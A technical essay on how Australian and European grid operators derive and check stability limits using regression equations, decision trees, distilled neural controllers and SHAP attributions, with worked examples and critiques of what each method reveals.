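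### What the 95% refers to

The 45 MW offset allows for the scatter of the simulated limits around the fitted equation. Blake's policy sets it at 1.65 times the standard error of the fit, so the standard error here is about 27 MW (45.144 / 1.65). If the errors are normally distributed, subtracting the offset puts the published limit below the true limit in about 95% of the simulated cases, and the published limit is too high in the other 5%. For example, a case three standard errors below the fitted line still has a published limit that is 37 MW too high.

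A larger offset gives more protection but reduces capacity. Covering 99% of cases would take an offset of 2.33 standard errors, or about 64 MW. The company that submits the equation chooses the offset, and according to Blake, the New South Wales grid company TransGrid used one large enough to cover every simulated case.

Engineers choose the study cases to cover a wide range of conditions, whether or not those conditions are common. Blake argues that the cases therefore have no statistical relation to actual operating conditions. For this reason, he does not interpret the 95% as the chance that the grid is within its true limit when the equation is binding (limiting the transfer).

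Suppose an equation sets the limit too high in 50 of 1,000 simulated cases, and these are exactly the cases with a heavy smelter load and a low voltage at Moorabool. The error rate in the simulations is 5% however often those conditions occur in operation, but the limit would be too high in 30% of the hours in which it binds if they make up 30% of those hours, and never if they do not occur. The 5% figure also measures the equation only against the simulations, so it leaves out any error in the simulator's own models.

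AEMO subtracts a separate operating margin for errors that arise when the equation is used. These errors occur because demand and generation drift within each five-minute interval, power stations miss their targets, and measurements are inaccurate. The limit changes by 9.928 MW for each kilovolt at Moorabool, so a 0.5% error in the measured voltage there shifts it by about 25 MW. Blake leaves modelling errors out of the margin on the grounds that engineers already make cautious assumptions where they are uncertain.

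The policy adds the full margin to the offset, so 45 and 25 MW become 70 MW. Engineers often combine independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which would give 51 MW. Blake considers this method invalid here, again because the curve fit does not represent a true statistical distribution of how the grid operates.

### A limit with nineteen terms

The equation for exports from Victoria to New South Wales, which AEMO calls NIL_V, is much harder to read. It limits exports to prevent transient instability after a fault on a 500 kV line between Hazelwood and South Morang, in which the rotors of Victoria's generators would speed up and pull ahead of those in the other states. Its 19 terms include flows to other states, generator outputs, demand in several areas, the inertia of five groups of machines and the number of units running at the Loy Yang power stations.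 The offset is 129 MW, which implies a standard error of about 78 MW, nearly three times that of the South Australian limit.

A second equation, NIL_O, covers the same fault when machines outside Victoria lose step with the rest. Its offset is 159 MW, and the lower of the two limits applies. Readers can learn from the two equations that the grid can lose stability in two ways, which engineers had to recognise and treat separately, but they can learn less from the coefficients within each equation.

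Victorian wind and solar power has a coefficient of +0.43 in NIL_V. Much of this could reflect the power balance, because in every simulated case exports to New South Wales must equal Victoria's generation plus imports from Tasmania, minus Victoria's demand, its flows to South Australia and losses. The output of the Loy Yang stations is not among the equation's 19 terms. The coefficient therefore may not mean that each extra megawatt of wind makes the grid stable enough to export another 0.43 MW.

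Suppose the grid was stable whenever Loy Yang's output stayed below a fixed level, regardless of anything else. The highest safe export would then be that level plus all other generation and imports, minus demand and the flows to South Australia. A regression would give a coefficient of about +1 to every other Victorian generator and −1 to every load, although none of them affected stability. The published coefficients have the same signs, ranging from +0.36 to +0.90 for other Victorian generation and from −0.34 to −0.82 for demand. Their magnitudes are below 1, so Loy Yang's output cannot be the only factor, but the wind coefficient alone is not evidence that wind improves stability. In the hypothetical case, the equation would still set correct limits in dispatch because it would indirectly cap Loy Yang's output, but it would be misleading as an explanation of what affects stability.

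Overlapping terms cause a further difficulty. Starting a unit at Loy Yang raises the unit count by one, which adds 40 MW to the limit. It also raises the inertia of the generators on the Latrobe Valley's 500 kV network, which adds about 8 MW for every 100 MW·s. A unit that stores 2,000 MW·s would therefore add 40 + 159, or 199 MW. Because the two inputs rise and fall together, a regression could move much of the weight from one to the other and predict almost the same limits, so neither coefficient shows what a unit contributes. (Correlated inputs also distort the scores that post-hoc methods give to opaque models.)

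Two other Victorian equations have fairly similar coefficients for many terms but very different ones for the reactors at Darlington Point, which absorb reactive power. Both equations limit imports from New South Wales to guard against voltage collapse in the south of that state, one after the loss of a large generator or the Tasmanian cable and the other after the loss of a line with several wind farms. An extra hydro unit at the Murray 2 station running as a synchronous condenser, a machine that spins to support the voltage without generating power, adds 50 MW to one limit and 43 MW to the other. But each megavar of reactors at Darlington Point lowers the limit by 0.11 MW in the first equation and 4.46 MW in the second. Switching off 20 MVAr of reactors there would therefore raise one limit by 2 MW and the other by 89 MW.

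The difference in contingencies may explain some of this discrepancy. The reactors may also have varied too little in the study cases, or always together with other equipment, for the regression to isolate their effect. Anyone can find the discrepancy in the published tables, but resolving it requires the study cases, and the limit advice contains only the coefficients fitted to them.

### Frequency reserves in Tasmania

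Regression also helps AEMO decide how much reserve Tasmania, which can run with little inertia, needs to keep its frequency within limits. AEMO's web page *Limits advice* explains that it uses regression because the calculation is complex and iterative. *Transfer Limit Advice* (Blake, 2014) describes the method. AEMO had a calculator that found the reserve requirement from demand, inertia and the size of the possible loss, but it ran only in real time. AEMO needed a substitute for forecasting dispatch, so it ran a spreadsheet version on hundreds of cases and fitted equations to the results.

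The physics here is simple enough to compare with the coefficients. Solved for r, the rate at which reserves must add power after a generator trip, the simplified nadir formula becomes

r = f0·ΔP² / (4·Ek·drop)

For a given permitted drop, the required reserve therefore grows with the square of the loss and shrinks as inertia rises. A single weighted sum cannot match this curve, so AEMO divided the range into four segments, fitted an equation to each and used whichever gave the highest requirement.

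The results follow the physics closely. With demand of 1,600 MW and 6,500 MW·s of inertia left after the trip, the equations for reserves that act within six seconds give a requirement of 89 MW for the loss of a 150 MW generator and 273 MW for a loss of 250 MW. The requirement rises by a factor of 3.1, compared with 2.8 in the simple formula. Reducing the inertia by 1,000 MW·s raises the requirement for the larger loss to 331 MW, an increase of 21%, compared with 18% in the formula. Higher demand lowers the requirement slightly, as expected if some demand falls with frequency.

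No single coefficient gives the effect of inertia, however, because each describes the slope of only one stretch of the curve. The inertia coefficient is −0.0024 in the first of the four equations and −0.068 in the fourth, 28 times as large. A reader needs to know the nadir formula to see why the slopes become steeper. Some coefficients are also physically odd. In the equation for five-minute reserves, an extra 1,000 MW·s of inertia slightly increases the requirement, by 1.4 MW. Inertia has little influence so long after a trip, so this is most likely an artefact of the fit.

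A good fit also depends on the calculator's accuracy. Blake limited the generation at risk to 250 MW until further studies had established whether the calculator was accurate for larger losses.

AEMO used fitted equations for the possible loss of Basslink, the cable to the mainland, even in real-time dispatch. It did so because a protection scheme also acts when Basslink trips while exporting, and the reserve requirement becomes highly non-linear. The calculator used the flow at that moment, so AEMO could have bought far too much reserve when the flow was about to move from a low level to a high one. An equation that includes the flow as a term lets the dispatch engine adjust the reserve and the flow together.

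### What companies must submit and who checks it

Outside Victoria, network owners calculate the stability limits and send them to AEMO. AEMO's *Limits Advice Guidelines* (2025) requires every type of limit to be submitted as an equation or an offset to an existing one, and does not allow graphs or tables. The network owner must identify the fault and the equipment that trips, and state its assumptions about operating conditions. It must also define every term, including which substations make up a regional load, and supply a live measurement for each term. An equation may not combine overheating limits with stability limits.

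Some of these demands exist because the dispatch engine accepts only linear terms in megawatts on the left-hand side of a constraint equation. AEMO also prefers companies to keep controllable generators and interconnectors out of squared terms, although its own NIL_V equation contains the square of the flow to South Australia. Another megawatt sent through Heywood lowers the limit on exports to New South Wales by 0.48 MW when the flow is zero and by 0.74 MW when the flow is 500 MW.

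The guidelines make limits traceable, so anyone with the published equation and the saved measurements can recompute a past limit to the megawatt and see which quantity changed it. They do not require an explanation of the physical mechanism. Only simulation can show whether a limit was right, so AEMO studies each new equation before using it and normally wants to receive it six weeks in advance.

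AEMO keeps checking the equation once it is in use, repeating its dynamic security assessment roughly every ten minutes. If the assessment finds the grid unstable while the transfer is within the equation's limit, the equation is wrong, and AEMO can tighten it and raise the case with the network company. For voltage stability, AEMO uses an online program that calculates the state of the grid after each contingency. According to Blake, both programs report whether the grid has passed the limit but not how far away the limit is. The voltage program also omits the reactive power margin that the rules require, so a grid state can pass this check and still break the rules.

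These checks can catch an equation that sets the limit too high, but only once the grid is already in a state where a fault could make it unstable. Transient instability develops too quickly for an operator to correct the limit after the fault. The checks are poor at catching an equation that sets the limit too low, because the grid is assessed as stable whether the true limit is 5 MW or 500 MW higher.

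AEMO has other ways to find limits that are too strict. It reviews constraints that bind and asks market participants to report any that seem to be performing badly. But Bryant notes that AEMO removes only overheating constraints from dispatch when they prove too strict, never stability constraints. He suggests that the control room has limited means of monitoring stability in real time and depends on the equations to do so.

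No outside body has a formal duty to oversee these limits. Among the markets Bryant reviewed, only Western Australia's separate market gives its regulator that task. He suggests that other jurisdictions may consider it impractical because there are so many limits, reviewing them takes specialist expertise, and network owners know things about their equipment that outsiders cannot. Publishing the equations only partly makes up for this. A generator that loses sales because of a strict limit has a reason to work through the equation and challenge it, but market participants lose nothing from a limit that is too lenient until the contingency occurs.

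## Decision trees and written rules

A decision tree sorts grid states into groups with a series of yes-or-no tests on measured quantities, and gives each group one verdict. Engineers can write every path through the tree as a rule, such as "if the reactive reserve is below 200 MVAr and the load is above 900 MW, the grid is unstable". A tree can also test the load only when reserves are low, whereas a limit equation gives the load the same weight whatever the reserve.

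### How a tree splits simulated cases

Suppose a region imports much of its power over two lines, and the contingency is the loss of one of them. Engineers simulate that loss from 1,000 operating states, and the voltage collapses in 300. For each state they record the region's load and its reactive reserve, which is the extra reactive power that local generators could still supply. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

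The training program tries many thresholds on each quantity and keeps the split that best separates stable from unstable states. A group's impurity measures how mixed it is and is commonly calculated as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of unstable states. It is zero when all the states have the same label and 0.5 when they divide evenly. In the full set, 30% of the states are unstable, so the impurity is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42. Splitting at a load of 1,000 MW produces two groups of 500 states, with 220 and 80 unstable ones, and an average impurity of 0.38. Splitting at a reserve of 200 MVAr produces a group of 400 states with 270 unstable ones and a group of 600 with 30. The average impurity is then 0.23, so the program splits on the reserve.

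It then treats each group as a new problem. Among the states with little reserve, the best split is at a load of 900 MW. If the program stops there, the tree has three end points, or leaves:

| Rule | States | Unstable | Verdict | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve below 200 MVAr, load above 900 MW | 280 | 260 | Unstable | 20 false alarms |
| Reserve below 200 MVAr, load up to 900 MW | 120 | 10 | Stable | 10 missed alarms |
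| Reserve of 200 MVAr or more | 600 | 30 | Stable | 30 missed alarms |

The tree is 94% accurate and agrees with the physics, since generators without reserve cannot hold up the voltage and a heavier load brings the grid closer to voltage collapse. But it misses 40 of the 300 unstable states. If a missed alarm is again treated as a hundred times worse than a false one, the grid operator should raise an alarm whenever the probability of instability exceeds about 1%. The share of unstable states is higher than that in all three leaves, so none of them can support a "stable" verdict. Splitting the 600 states with ample reserve by whether their load exceeds 1,300 MW would produce a leaf that can, with 2 unstable states out of 560. Avoiding missed alarms therefore tends to require a larger tree, which is harder to read.

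*Machine learning, neural networks and statistical pattern recognition for voltage security* (Wehenkel, Van Cutsem and colleagues, 1994) describes a decision tree for a test grid with seven buses. The program could choose from 28 quantities, and its tree used three of them in seven tests. Two of the three, apparently a voltage and a reactive reserve, supplied 97% of the tree's information. On 1,250 new states, the tree produced 15 missed alarms and 32 false alarms, an accuracy of 96.2%.

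### Trees at Électricité de France and Hydro-Québec

Louis Wehenkel, an engineer at the University of Liège, began working on machine learning for transient stability in the mid-1980s. *Automatic learning approaches for electric power systems* (Wehenkel, 2001) dates his collaboration with the French utility Électricité de France (EDF) to the early 1990s. At that time, engineers set up each simulation by hand and used the result to decide what to try next. They could study only as many cases as they could digest, and the conclusions depended heavily on who had carried out the study. Wehenkel's alternative was to simulate thousands of randomly sampled states and let a program summarise them.

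The argument for decision trees was that engineers could check their summaries of simulation results. Neural networks could also summarise the results, and in the late 1960s machine learning had been proposed for security assessment only because of its speed. In 1997 Wehenkel argued in *Machine-Learning Approaches to Power-System Security Assessment* that tree rules describe a particular grid much as a human expert would, so the engineers responsible for security studies can appraise, criticise and eventually adopt them. A tree also picks out the few quantities that matter from a long list of candidates.

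Adoption was slow. *Decision Tree Based Transient Stability Method* (Wehenkel and Pavella, 1994) describes the first large project, a transient-stability study on the French high-voltage grid. A similar study followed for the lines that carry power south from James Bay in the Hydro-Québec system. Neither led to a tool in a control centre. In 1997, Wehenkel wrote that the approach still had no large-scale industrial application, and blamed weak learning methods and a lack of computing power for simulations.

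In early 1998, EDF's control centre adopted new voltage-stability rules for south-eastern France, developed with the same combination of random simulation and statistical learning. Wehenkel reports that the rules cut operating costs by about $2 million in one year, but he does not say whether they took the form of a tree. EDF also used the method to study its defence against blackouts. That study drew on more than 800 candidate measurements, sorted the simulated breakdowns into about 40 types, and produced trees that could detect a voltage collapse in one part of the grid early enough to act.

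### The cost in accuracy

Wehenkel and colleagues ran a harder test than the seven-bus grid on the power system of Brittany, in western France. They simulated the loss of 600 MW of local generation from 2,312 operating states and gave the program 154 quantities measured after the loss. The tree used nine of them. On the half of the states kept for testing, its error rate was 8.5%, with 3.8% false alarms and 4.7% missed alarms. Most of the missed alarms were states whose load margin was below the required level. The voltage collapsed outright in only about two of them, or 0.2% of the test states.

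In a companion study, the models predicted the outcome from measurements taken before the loss. Neural networks were more accurate than trees but took far longer to train. Wehenkel and colleagues trained one network to estimate the load margin, and it misclassified 4.5% of the states. They could eliminate almost all of its missed alarms, but this raised the total error to 5.0%. The network's output varies smoothly, so engineers can make this kind of adjustment by moving the alarm threshold a little at a time. In a small tree, they can only change the classification of a whole leaf. In the invented example, turning the 600-state leaf into an alarm would catch 30 more unstable states and add 570 false alarms.

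How much accuracy an interpretable model loses depends on the problem. Wehenkel also gives a simple example with one generator connected to a large grid, in which models use the generator's active and reactive power to predict the longest fault it can survive. A weighted sum was off by 8 milliseconds on average, a formula with squares and products by 1 millisecond, and a neural network by 0.4 milliseconds. Choosing the formula over the neural network loses very little accuracy here. However, Wehenkel warns that large practical problems are usually less favourable, and ranks trees among the less accurate methods in general, with many exceptions.

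Wehenkel's later work moved towards models that are harder to read. His 2018 talk, *Machine Learning for Probabilistic Power Systems Reliability Management*, compares nine methods for predicting the next day's operating costs and risks, and none of them is a single tree. For total cost, a neural network scored 0.96 out of a maximum of 1, while two linear methods scored 0.79 and 0.82. An ensemble of trees did best on the risk of service interruptions, with 0.75. Combining many trees reduces the effect of errors specific to any one tree, but makes the reasoning hard to follow.

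### Sparse oblique trees

An ordinary tree tests one quantity at a time, so it handles combinations of quantities badly. If the highest safe load rises steadily with the reactive reserve, the true boundary is a sloping line, and the tree has to approximate it with a staircase in which each step needs another split. An oblique tree tests a weighted sum at each node, so it can represent the sloping line with a single split, and each of its tests resembles a small limit equation.

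Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Tree for Power System Security Rules Extraction and Embedding*, require security rules to be accurate, understandable to operators and usable as constraints in an optimisation. Ordinary oblique trees fail the second requirement, because each test gives some weight to almost every input. On the 118-bus grid in their study, that means more than 340 line flows and generator outputs per test, plus the loads. They therefore choose the weights θ at each node by minimising

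impurity + λ₁·Σ|θ| + λ₂·Σθ²

The λ₁ term sets the weights of unimportant inputs to exactly zero. Used alone, it tends to keep one of several correlated line flows and drop the rest, so the λ₂ term is added to retain the related ones.

With depth (the number of tests on the longest path) capped at six, the dense trees averaged between 29 and 43 leaves on three test grids, and the sparse trees averaged about half as many. The sparse trees were also about two percentage points more accurate, because the penalties kept them from fitting peculiarities of the training data. So a more readable tree can also be more accurate than a less readable one.

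Trees that split on weighted sums may not do as well at predicting voltage collapse, because the boundary of voltage stability is curved. Hou and colleagues labelled a state secure if the line flows would stay within their limits after the loss of any one element, and calculated those flows with linear factors. The true boundary in their data therefore consists of flat pieces, which suits this kind of tree particularly well.

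### Training a network that a tree can imitate

Developers who want a neural network's accuracy can keep the network and train a decision tree on its predictions instead of on the simulation results. The tree then serves as a post-hoc explanation, and the path a given state takes through it is offered as the rule behind the network's prediction. But a small tree often imitates a network badly. Wang and colleagues trained a network to 97.3% accuracy in predicting transient stability on an 85-bus model of a Chinese regional grid. The tree that imitated it was 75.0% accurate and matched the network's predictions in 76.1% of cases.

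Tree regularisation changes how the network learns. Its training minimises

prediction error + σ × average path length of the imitating tree

so the network pays a penalty whenever the tree needs long paths to copy it, and settles on a simpler boundary. The path length has no usable gradient, so a second network learns to estimate it from the first one's 126,452 weights. (This helper is about a thousand times larger than the network it monitors.) Wang and colleagues also gave the tree ready-made physical terms, such as the sine of a generator's angle and the product of a bus's voltage and load. The strength of the penalty, σ, made a large difference to their 2024 results:

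| Penalty strength σ | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 97.1% | 83.2% | 84.7% |
| 0.1 | 95.3% | 88.2% | 91.3% |
| 1 | 94.3% | 92.6% | 97.1% |
| 10 | 86.9% | 84.6% | 97.4% |
| 100 | 42.1% | 43.0% | 99.1% |

Under the strongest penalty, the tree and the network agree almost perfectly and are both wrong more than half the time. The best compromise is at σ = 1, where the network's error rate is 5.7%, nearly twice the 2.9% under the weakest penalty. An earlier form of tree regularisation did somewhat worse on the same grid at that strength, with 93.1% accuracy for the network, 89.0% for the tree and 93.9% agreement.

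Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations applies here too, because the tree's rules can explain the network only where the two agree. At σ = 1, they disagree in 29 out of 1,000 cases, according to the published rates. One of them must be right in each of these cases, so their accuracies imply that the network is right in about 23 and the tree in about 6. A control room could run both models and simulate every case where they disagree.

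Cases in which the network and the tree are both wrong are more of a problem. In about 51 of every 1,000 cases, the operator would see a wrong assessment with a matching rule to support it. Wang and colleagues do not say how many of the errors are missed alarms. The tree is only 1.7 percentage points less accurate than the network, so a company that accepts Rudin's argument for readable models could use the tree alone.

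### A grid controller copied into a tree

Even when a tree and a network give the same output, they may reach it differently. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a tree to imitate a neural network, then let the tree run a simulated grid by itself. The task was control rather than stability assessment. The network had learned by trial and error to relieve overloaded lines on a 14-bus grid by changing how equipment connects to the busbars in substations, choosing among 219 actions. The researchers recorded its choices in states where at least one line was above 85% of its limit, then used those choices to fit a tree with 100 leaves and a depth of 18.

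The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of the test states and one of its top three in 99.9%. It also kept the grid running for longer, completing 59 of 100 simulated three-week periods, compared with 37 for the network and 3 when nobody intervened. One likely reason is that the network was only partly trained and still chose some of its actions at random, whereas the tree always chooses the same action in the same state. A random forest of 100 trees had 190,628 nodes, compared with 199 for the single tree, but also completed 59 periods.

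The network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree relied mainly on which busbar each piece of equipment was connected to. The tree is therefore a poor explanation of the network, however well it performs, and needs its own tests as a new controller.

In one of those tests, the tree completed the full three weeks but briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. The simulator allows short overloads, so the run counted as a success. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the tree may not distinguish finely enough between similar states, and warn that rules about busbar connections may fail when the same connections occur under different electrical conditions. They recommend pairing any such tree with contingency checks, filters that block dangerous actions and a cautious fallback.

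### When a tree stops being readable

A tree of depth d can have up to 2^d leaves, or 262,144 at depth 18, but most trees have far fewer, so depth alone is a poor guide to readability. Readability also depends on the reader's task. An operator who questions one verdict has to follow only one path, and even the 18 tests on the distilled tree's longest path would take just a few minutes to check. An engineer who must approve that tree for use has to consider whether the verdict at each of its 100 leaves holds for every state that could reach it. The seven-test tree for the small grid is manageable for both.

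The content of the tests also matters. The physical terms appeared about 13 times in the average rule that Wang and colleagues extracted. Each term has a clear meaning, but few people could say what a rule with 13 of them implies about the grid. Wehenkel prints the complete neural network for the one-generator example as a ten-line formula with every coefficient, but hardly anyone could learn from it how the generator behaves.

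A readable tree may also be one of several that fit the data about equally well. Hou and colleagues point out that an ordinary tree's rules can change considerably when a few training samples change. Suppose an engineer adds fifty simulations and the tree's first test switches from reactive reserve to voltage, although the grid is the same. Neither version of the tree should then be treated as an explanation of why the grid collapses.

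### Whether a readable rule is a safe one

A rule can be easy to read and still be wrong. In the invented example, "a reserve of 200 MVAr or more means stable" is the simplest of the three rules and accounts for 30 of the 40 missed alarms. But an engineer can see that it sets no upper limit on the load. Since the remaining line can deliver only a limited amount of power, the rule cannot hold at every load, and a few simulations at high load would show where it fails. With a neural network, the engineer would have to find the same gap without a written rule to inspect.

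Reading a rule helps less when nothing in it looks wrong. When Hou and colleagues used their sparse rules as constraints in choosing generator outputs, between 4% and 15% of the resulting states were still insecure, depending on the grid, compared with between 24% and 47% without the rules. The overload in the busbar experiment was similarly hard to foresee from the tree. The tree's upper levels mostly check which busbar a piece of equipment is connected to. Each check is clear, but none of them gives the loading of the line that exceeded its limit. Dmitruka and Freivalds found the overload by running the simulation.

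## Attributing a prediction to its inputs

Engineers can read the tests that led to a decision tree's prediction, but a neural network has no such tests. Those who want a neural network's accuracy therefore often ask how much each input contributed to a prediction. An attribution method assigns each input a number for its contribution. The best-known method in grid research is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis* lists uses of SHAP in transient stability, reactive power control at solar plants and the diagnosis of risks on transmission lines. Sadric et al. study attributions for graph neural networks.

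### The Shapley value

SHAP builds on a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Each player receives their average contribution over every order in which the team could assemble. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction and a baseline.

The order matters because inputs interact. Suppose a surrogate has learned the simplified nadir formula perfectly, and reserves always respond at 0.15 GW per second. In the baseline state, the largest unit produces 0.6 GW, the other machines store 200 GW·s, and the nadir after a trip is 49.85 Hz. In the present state, the unit produces 1.2 GW, the stored energy is 120 GW·s, and the nadir is 49.0 Hz. The Shapley value divides the 0.85 Hz difference by changing one input at a time, in both orders:

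| Order | Effect of unit size | Effect of stored energy |
|---|---|---|
| Unit size changes first | −0.45 Hz | −0.40 Hz |
| Stored energy changes first | −0.75 Hz | −0.10 Hz |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.60 Hz | −0.25 Hz |

For n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i, and v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, each fraction is one half, as in the table.

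*Application of Machine Learning for Power System Frequency Stability* (Kilembe, 2025), a University of Strathclyde thesis, describes finding v(S) by retraining the model on only the inputs in S. That would take 2ⁿ models, or about 10⁸² for the 272-input surrogate that Arowolo and colleagues tested. In practice, SHAP software keeps the one trained model and fills in the missing inputs from a set of reference states, so the baseline is the average prediction over those states. Faster algorithms use the structure of tree ensembles or the weights of a neural network to avoid working through every possible S.

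SHAP values have the same unit as the prediction and add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. In *Using SHAP Values and Machine Learning to Understand Trends*, Hamilton and Papadopoulos prefer SHAP to permutation importance and LIME. Permutation importance ranks inputs by how much accuracy the model loses when each one is shuffled, but it does not show whether an input raises or lowers the prediction. LIME fits a simple model to the predictions near one state, and its results depend on how the user defines "near".

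### A line flow on a nine-bus grid

In *Interpretable Machine Learning for power systems*, Ahmad, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) tested SHAP on a problem with a known answer. Their grid has nine buses, three generators and a constant demand of 315 MW. They drew the outputs of generators 2 and 3 independently at random between 0 and 500 MW, and generator 1 made up the balance. For 1,001 such states, they calculated the line flows with a DC load flow, a linear approximation that leaves out reactive power and losses. They then trained a model for each line to predict its flow from the outputs of generators 2 and 3. Each was a boosted-tree model, which sums the predictions of many small trees.

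For the line between buses 4 and 5, SHAP breaks one prediction down as follows:

| | Flow (MW) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −102.3 |
| Generator 2 at 15.0 MW | +82.6 |
| Generator 3 at 267.8 MW | −10.2 |
| **Prediction** | **−29.9** |

A negative flow means that power runs from bus 5 to bus 4. Generator 3 produces almost 18 times as much power as generator 2 but receives much less credit, because its output is close to its average in the data. Across all the states, however, generator 3 is more important than generator 2.

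The derivation for a linear model is short. Let the prediction be b + Σwⱼxⱼ, with independent inputs. While an input is unknown, it contributes its average, wⱼ·E[Xⱼ]. When input i becomes known, its contribution changes to wᵢxᵢ, whatever the other inputs are. Every order therefore gives the same difference:

φᵢ = wᵢ·(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ])

If xᵢ rises by 1 MW, φᵢ changes by wᵢ, so the slope of the SHAP value equals the model's coefficient. In a DC load flow, this coefficient is the power transfer distribution factor, which is the change in the line's flow when generator i produces one more megawatt and generator 1 produces one less. Engineers can calculate it from the network data, and for this line it is −0.3613 for generator 2 and −0.6152 for generator 3. Ahmad and colleagues recovered −0.3613 and −0.6151 from the SHAP values, and the values for the other eight lines matched just as closely.

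The numerical match is weaker evidence than it looks. Ahmad and colleagues describe checking the method by fitting the sum of the SHAP values to the generator outputs. That sum always equals the prediction minus the baseline, so the check would give the same result even if the method had swapped the two generators' SHAP values. The link between each SHAP value and the physics depends on the algebra, which holds only for linear models.

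### Why the slope fails in stability problems

Stability problems are rarely linear. In the nadir example, the surrogate is perfect, but the slope of the largest unit's SHAP value is still wrong as a sensitivity. In the present state, turning that unit down raises the nadir by 1.67 Hz per gigawatt. The slope is only 1.33 Hz per gigawatt, because half of it comes from a grid with 200 GW·s of stored energy, where the unit's size matters less. An engineer who relied on the slope would underestimate the effect by a fifth.

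The error can be much larger where the grid's behaviour changes abruptly, such as when a generator reaches its field current limit or the load passes the nose of the power-voltage curve. A SHAP value averages over the steps from the baseline to the present state, and some of those steps may lie on the other side of such a limit.

### Frequency in three European grids

An early application to frequency stability used operating records. Kruse, Schäfer and Witthaut (2021), in *Revealing drivers and risks for power grid frequency stability with explainable AI*, trained boosted trees on hourly data from 2015 to 2019 for Continental Europe, the Nordic countries and Great Britain. Their 66 inputs included demand, generation by type, forecast errors, prices and ramps, which are changes from one hour to the next. The models predicted four indicators for each hour, among them the steepest change of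 frequency around the start of the hour and the largest deviation within it. (They call the second indicator the nadir, but it can be a rise and need not follow the loss of a generator.)

The models did best in Continental Europe, where they explained about 70% of the variation. Their scores were the lowest of the three grids in Britain. They beat the average daily pattern there by a factor of up to 14.7, but mostly because that pattern explains so little. For the largest deviation, SHAP ranked the demand ramp first in Continental Europe and forecast errors first in the Nordic grid. In Britain, many inputs had similar importance, with wind and solar slightly higher than the rest.

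Some of the results made physical sense. Power stations change their output in steps at the start of each trading hour. In the SHAP attributions, ramps of fast-moving plants pushed the frequency in the same direction as the ramp, while ramps of slow plants pushed it in the opposite direction. British gas plants are fast, but their attributed effect resembled that of slow plants. Kruse and colleagues explain that gas is Britain's main source of balancing reserve, so the change in frequency causes the gas ramp, not the other way round.

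Stored energy also ranked near the bottom. Kruse and colleagues used total synchronous generation as a proxy for stored energy, and the proxy's average effect was negligible in all three grids. In Britain, it influenced the rate of change of frequency only when synchronous generation fell below about 20 GW. The average covers ordinary hours, which contain few of the large trips that make stored energy important, so an engineer who dropped low-ranked inputs from the model would remove the one that matters most in an emergency.

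Nikoltchovska, Pütz and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise in *Probabilistic and Explainable Machine Learning for Tabular Power Grid Data*, using data from 2020 to 2023 for Continental Europe and the Nordic grid. Their models were also weak at predicting the largest deviation, and the researchers suspect that the inputs represent inertia and power imbalances poorly. SHAP cannot attribute a prediction to a cause that is missing from the inputs. Their boosted-tree model explained about 35% of the variation in the Nordic rate of change of frequency, and the SHAP values do not account for the rest because they divide up only what the model predicts.

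### Simulated faults on a 39-bus grid

Simulation lets researchers study severe events that are rare in the records. Hamilton and Papadopoulos used it to predict the critical clearing time, which is the longest a short circuit can last without making the generators lose step. They trained a separate model for faults at each bus of a 39-bus test grid and another for the shortest of the 39 times. The inputs describe the grid before the fault, so an operator could still act on the result. They then compared the SHAP values of inputs such as one generator's output across all the models. The comparison shows whether a higher output lengthens or shortens the critical clearing time for faults at each bus.

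*Explainable machine learning* (Kilembe, Hamilton and Papadopoulos, 2025) applies the same idea to local differences in frequency just after a generator trip. Kilembe's thesis gives the details. The test grid is a 60 Hz version of the 39-bus grid, with wind power replacing some synchronous generation in one area. The simulated contingency is the loss of the generator with the highest output, excluding one very large machine that represents an external system. At each bus, one neural network predicts the frequency nadir and another predicts the initial rate of change of frequency, making 78 networks in total. An additional network predicts the worst rate of change anywhere on the grid.

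In one state, this last network predicted a fall of 0.353 Hz per second, against a baseline of 0.327. SHAP attributed an increase of 0.24 to the 297 MW output of generator 7, and a reduction of 0.16 to the 800 MVA rating of generator 4. The remaining inputs accounted for the rest of the difference. A prediction close to the baseline can therefore result from large effects that nearly cancel, which an operator who saw only the prediction would not know.

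### From SHAP values to operating constraints

Kilembe and colleagues also tested whether the attributions were useful for running the grid. They took the most important controllable input, added one constraint on it to the program that sets generator outputs, and simulated the contingency again. They did this once for bus 34, the most vulnerable bus, and once for the worst bus in each state. Both times the chosen input was the rating of generator 4, which depends on how many of its units are running. The table shows how fast the frequency fell, in Hz per second:

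| Target | Constraint on generator 4 | Average fall, before and after | Steepest fall, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus 34 | Lowest rating, 200 MVA | 0.268 → 0.211 | 0.412 → 0.337 |
| Worst bus on the grid | Highest rating, 800 MVA | 0.324 → 0.270 | 0.412 → 0.378 |

Each constraint improved its own target, but an operator cannot follow both. Kilembe explains that a higher rating adds inertia to the area that lacks it. A low rating probably helps bus 34 because generator 4 can then no longer be the large unit that trips nearby. The attributions were informative in both cases, but which rating they supported depended on the choice of target.

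Kilembe warns that the relationships SHAP uncovers are not necessarily causal. The constraints should improve stability on average, but they don't guarantee an improvement in any particular state and may make some states less stable. One reason is that when a constraint lowers one generator's output, others must produce more to meet demand, and their combined effect on stability can outweigh the gain.

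Another weakness of the thesis's formula for choosing a constraint is that it takes the direction from the sign of an input's average SHAP value. If the average is negative, the program should keep the input low. But in the linear model above, the SHAP value wᵢ·(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]) averages zero over the reference states, whatever the value of wᵢ. The sign may therefore reflect little more than which states engineers chose to average over. The formula needs to take the direction from how the SHAP value changes as the input rises.

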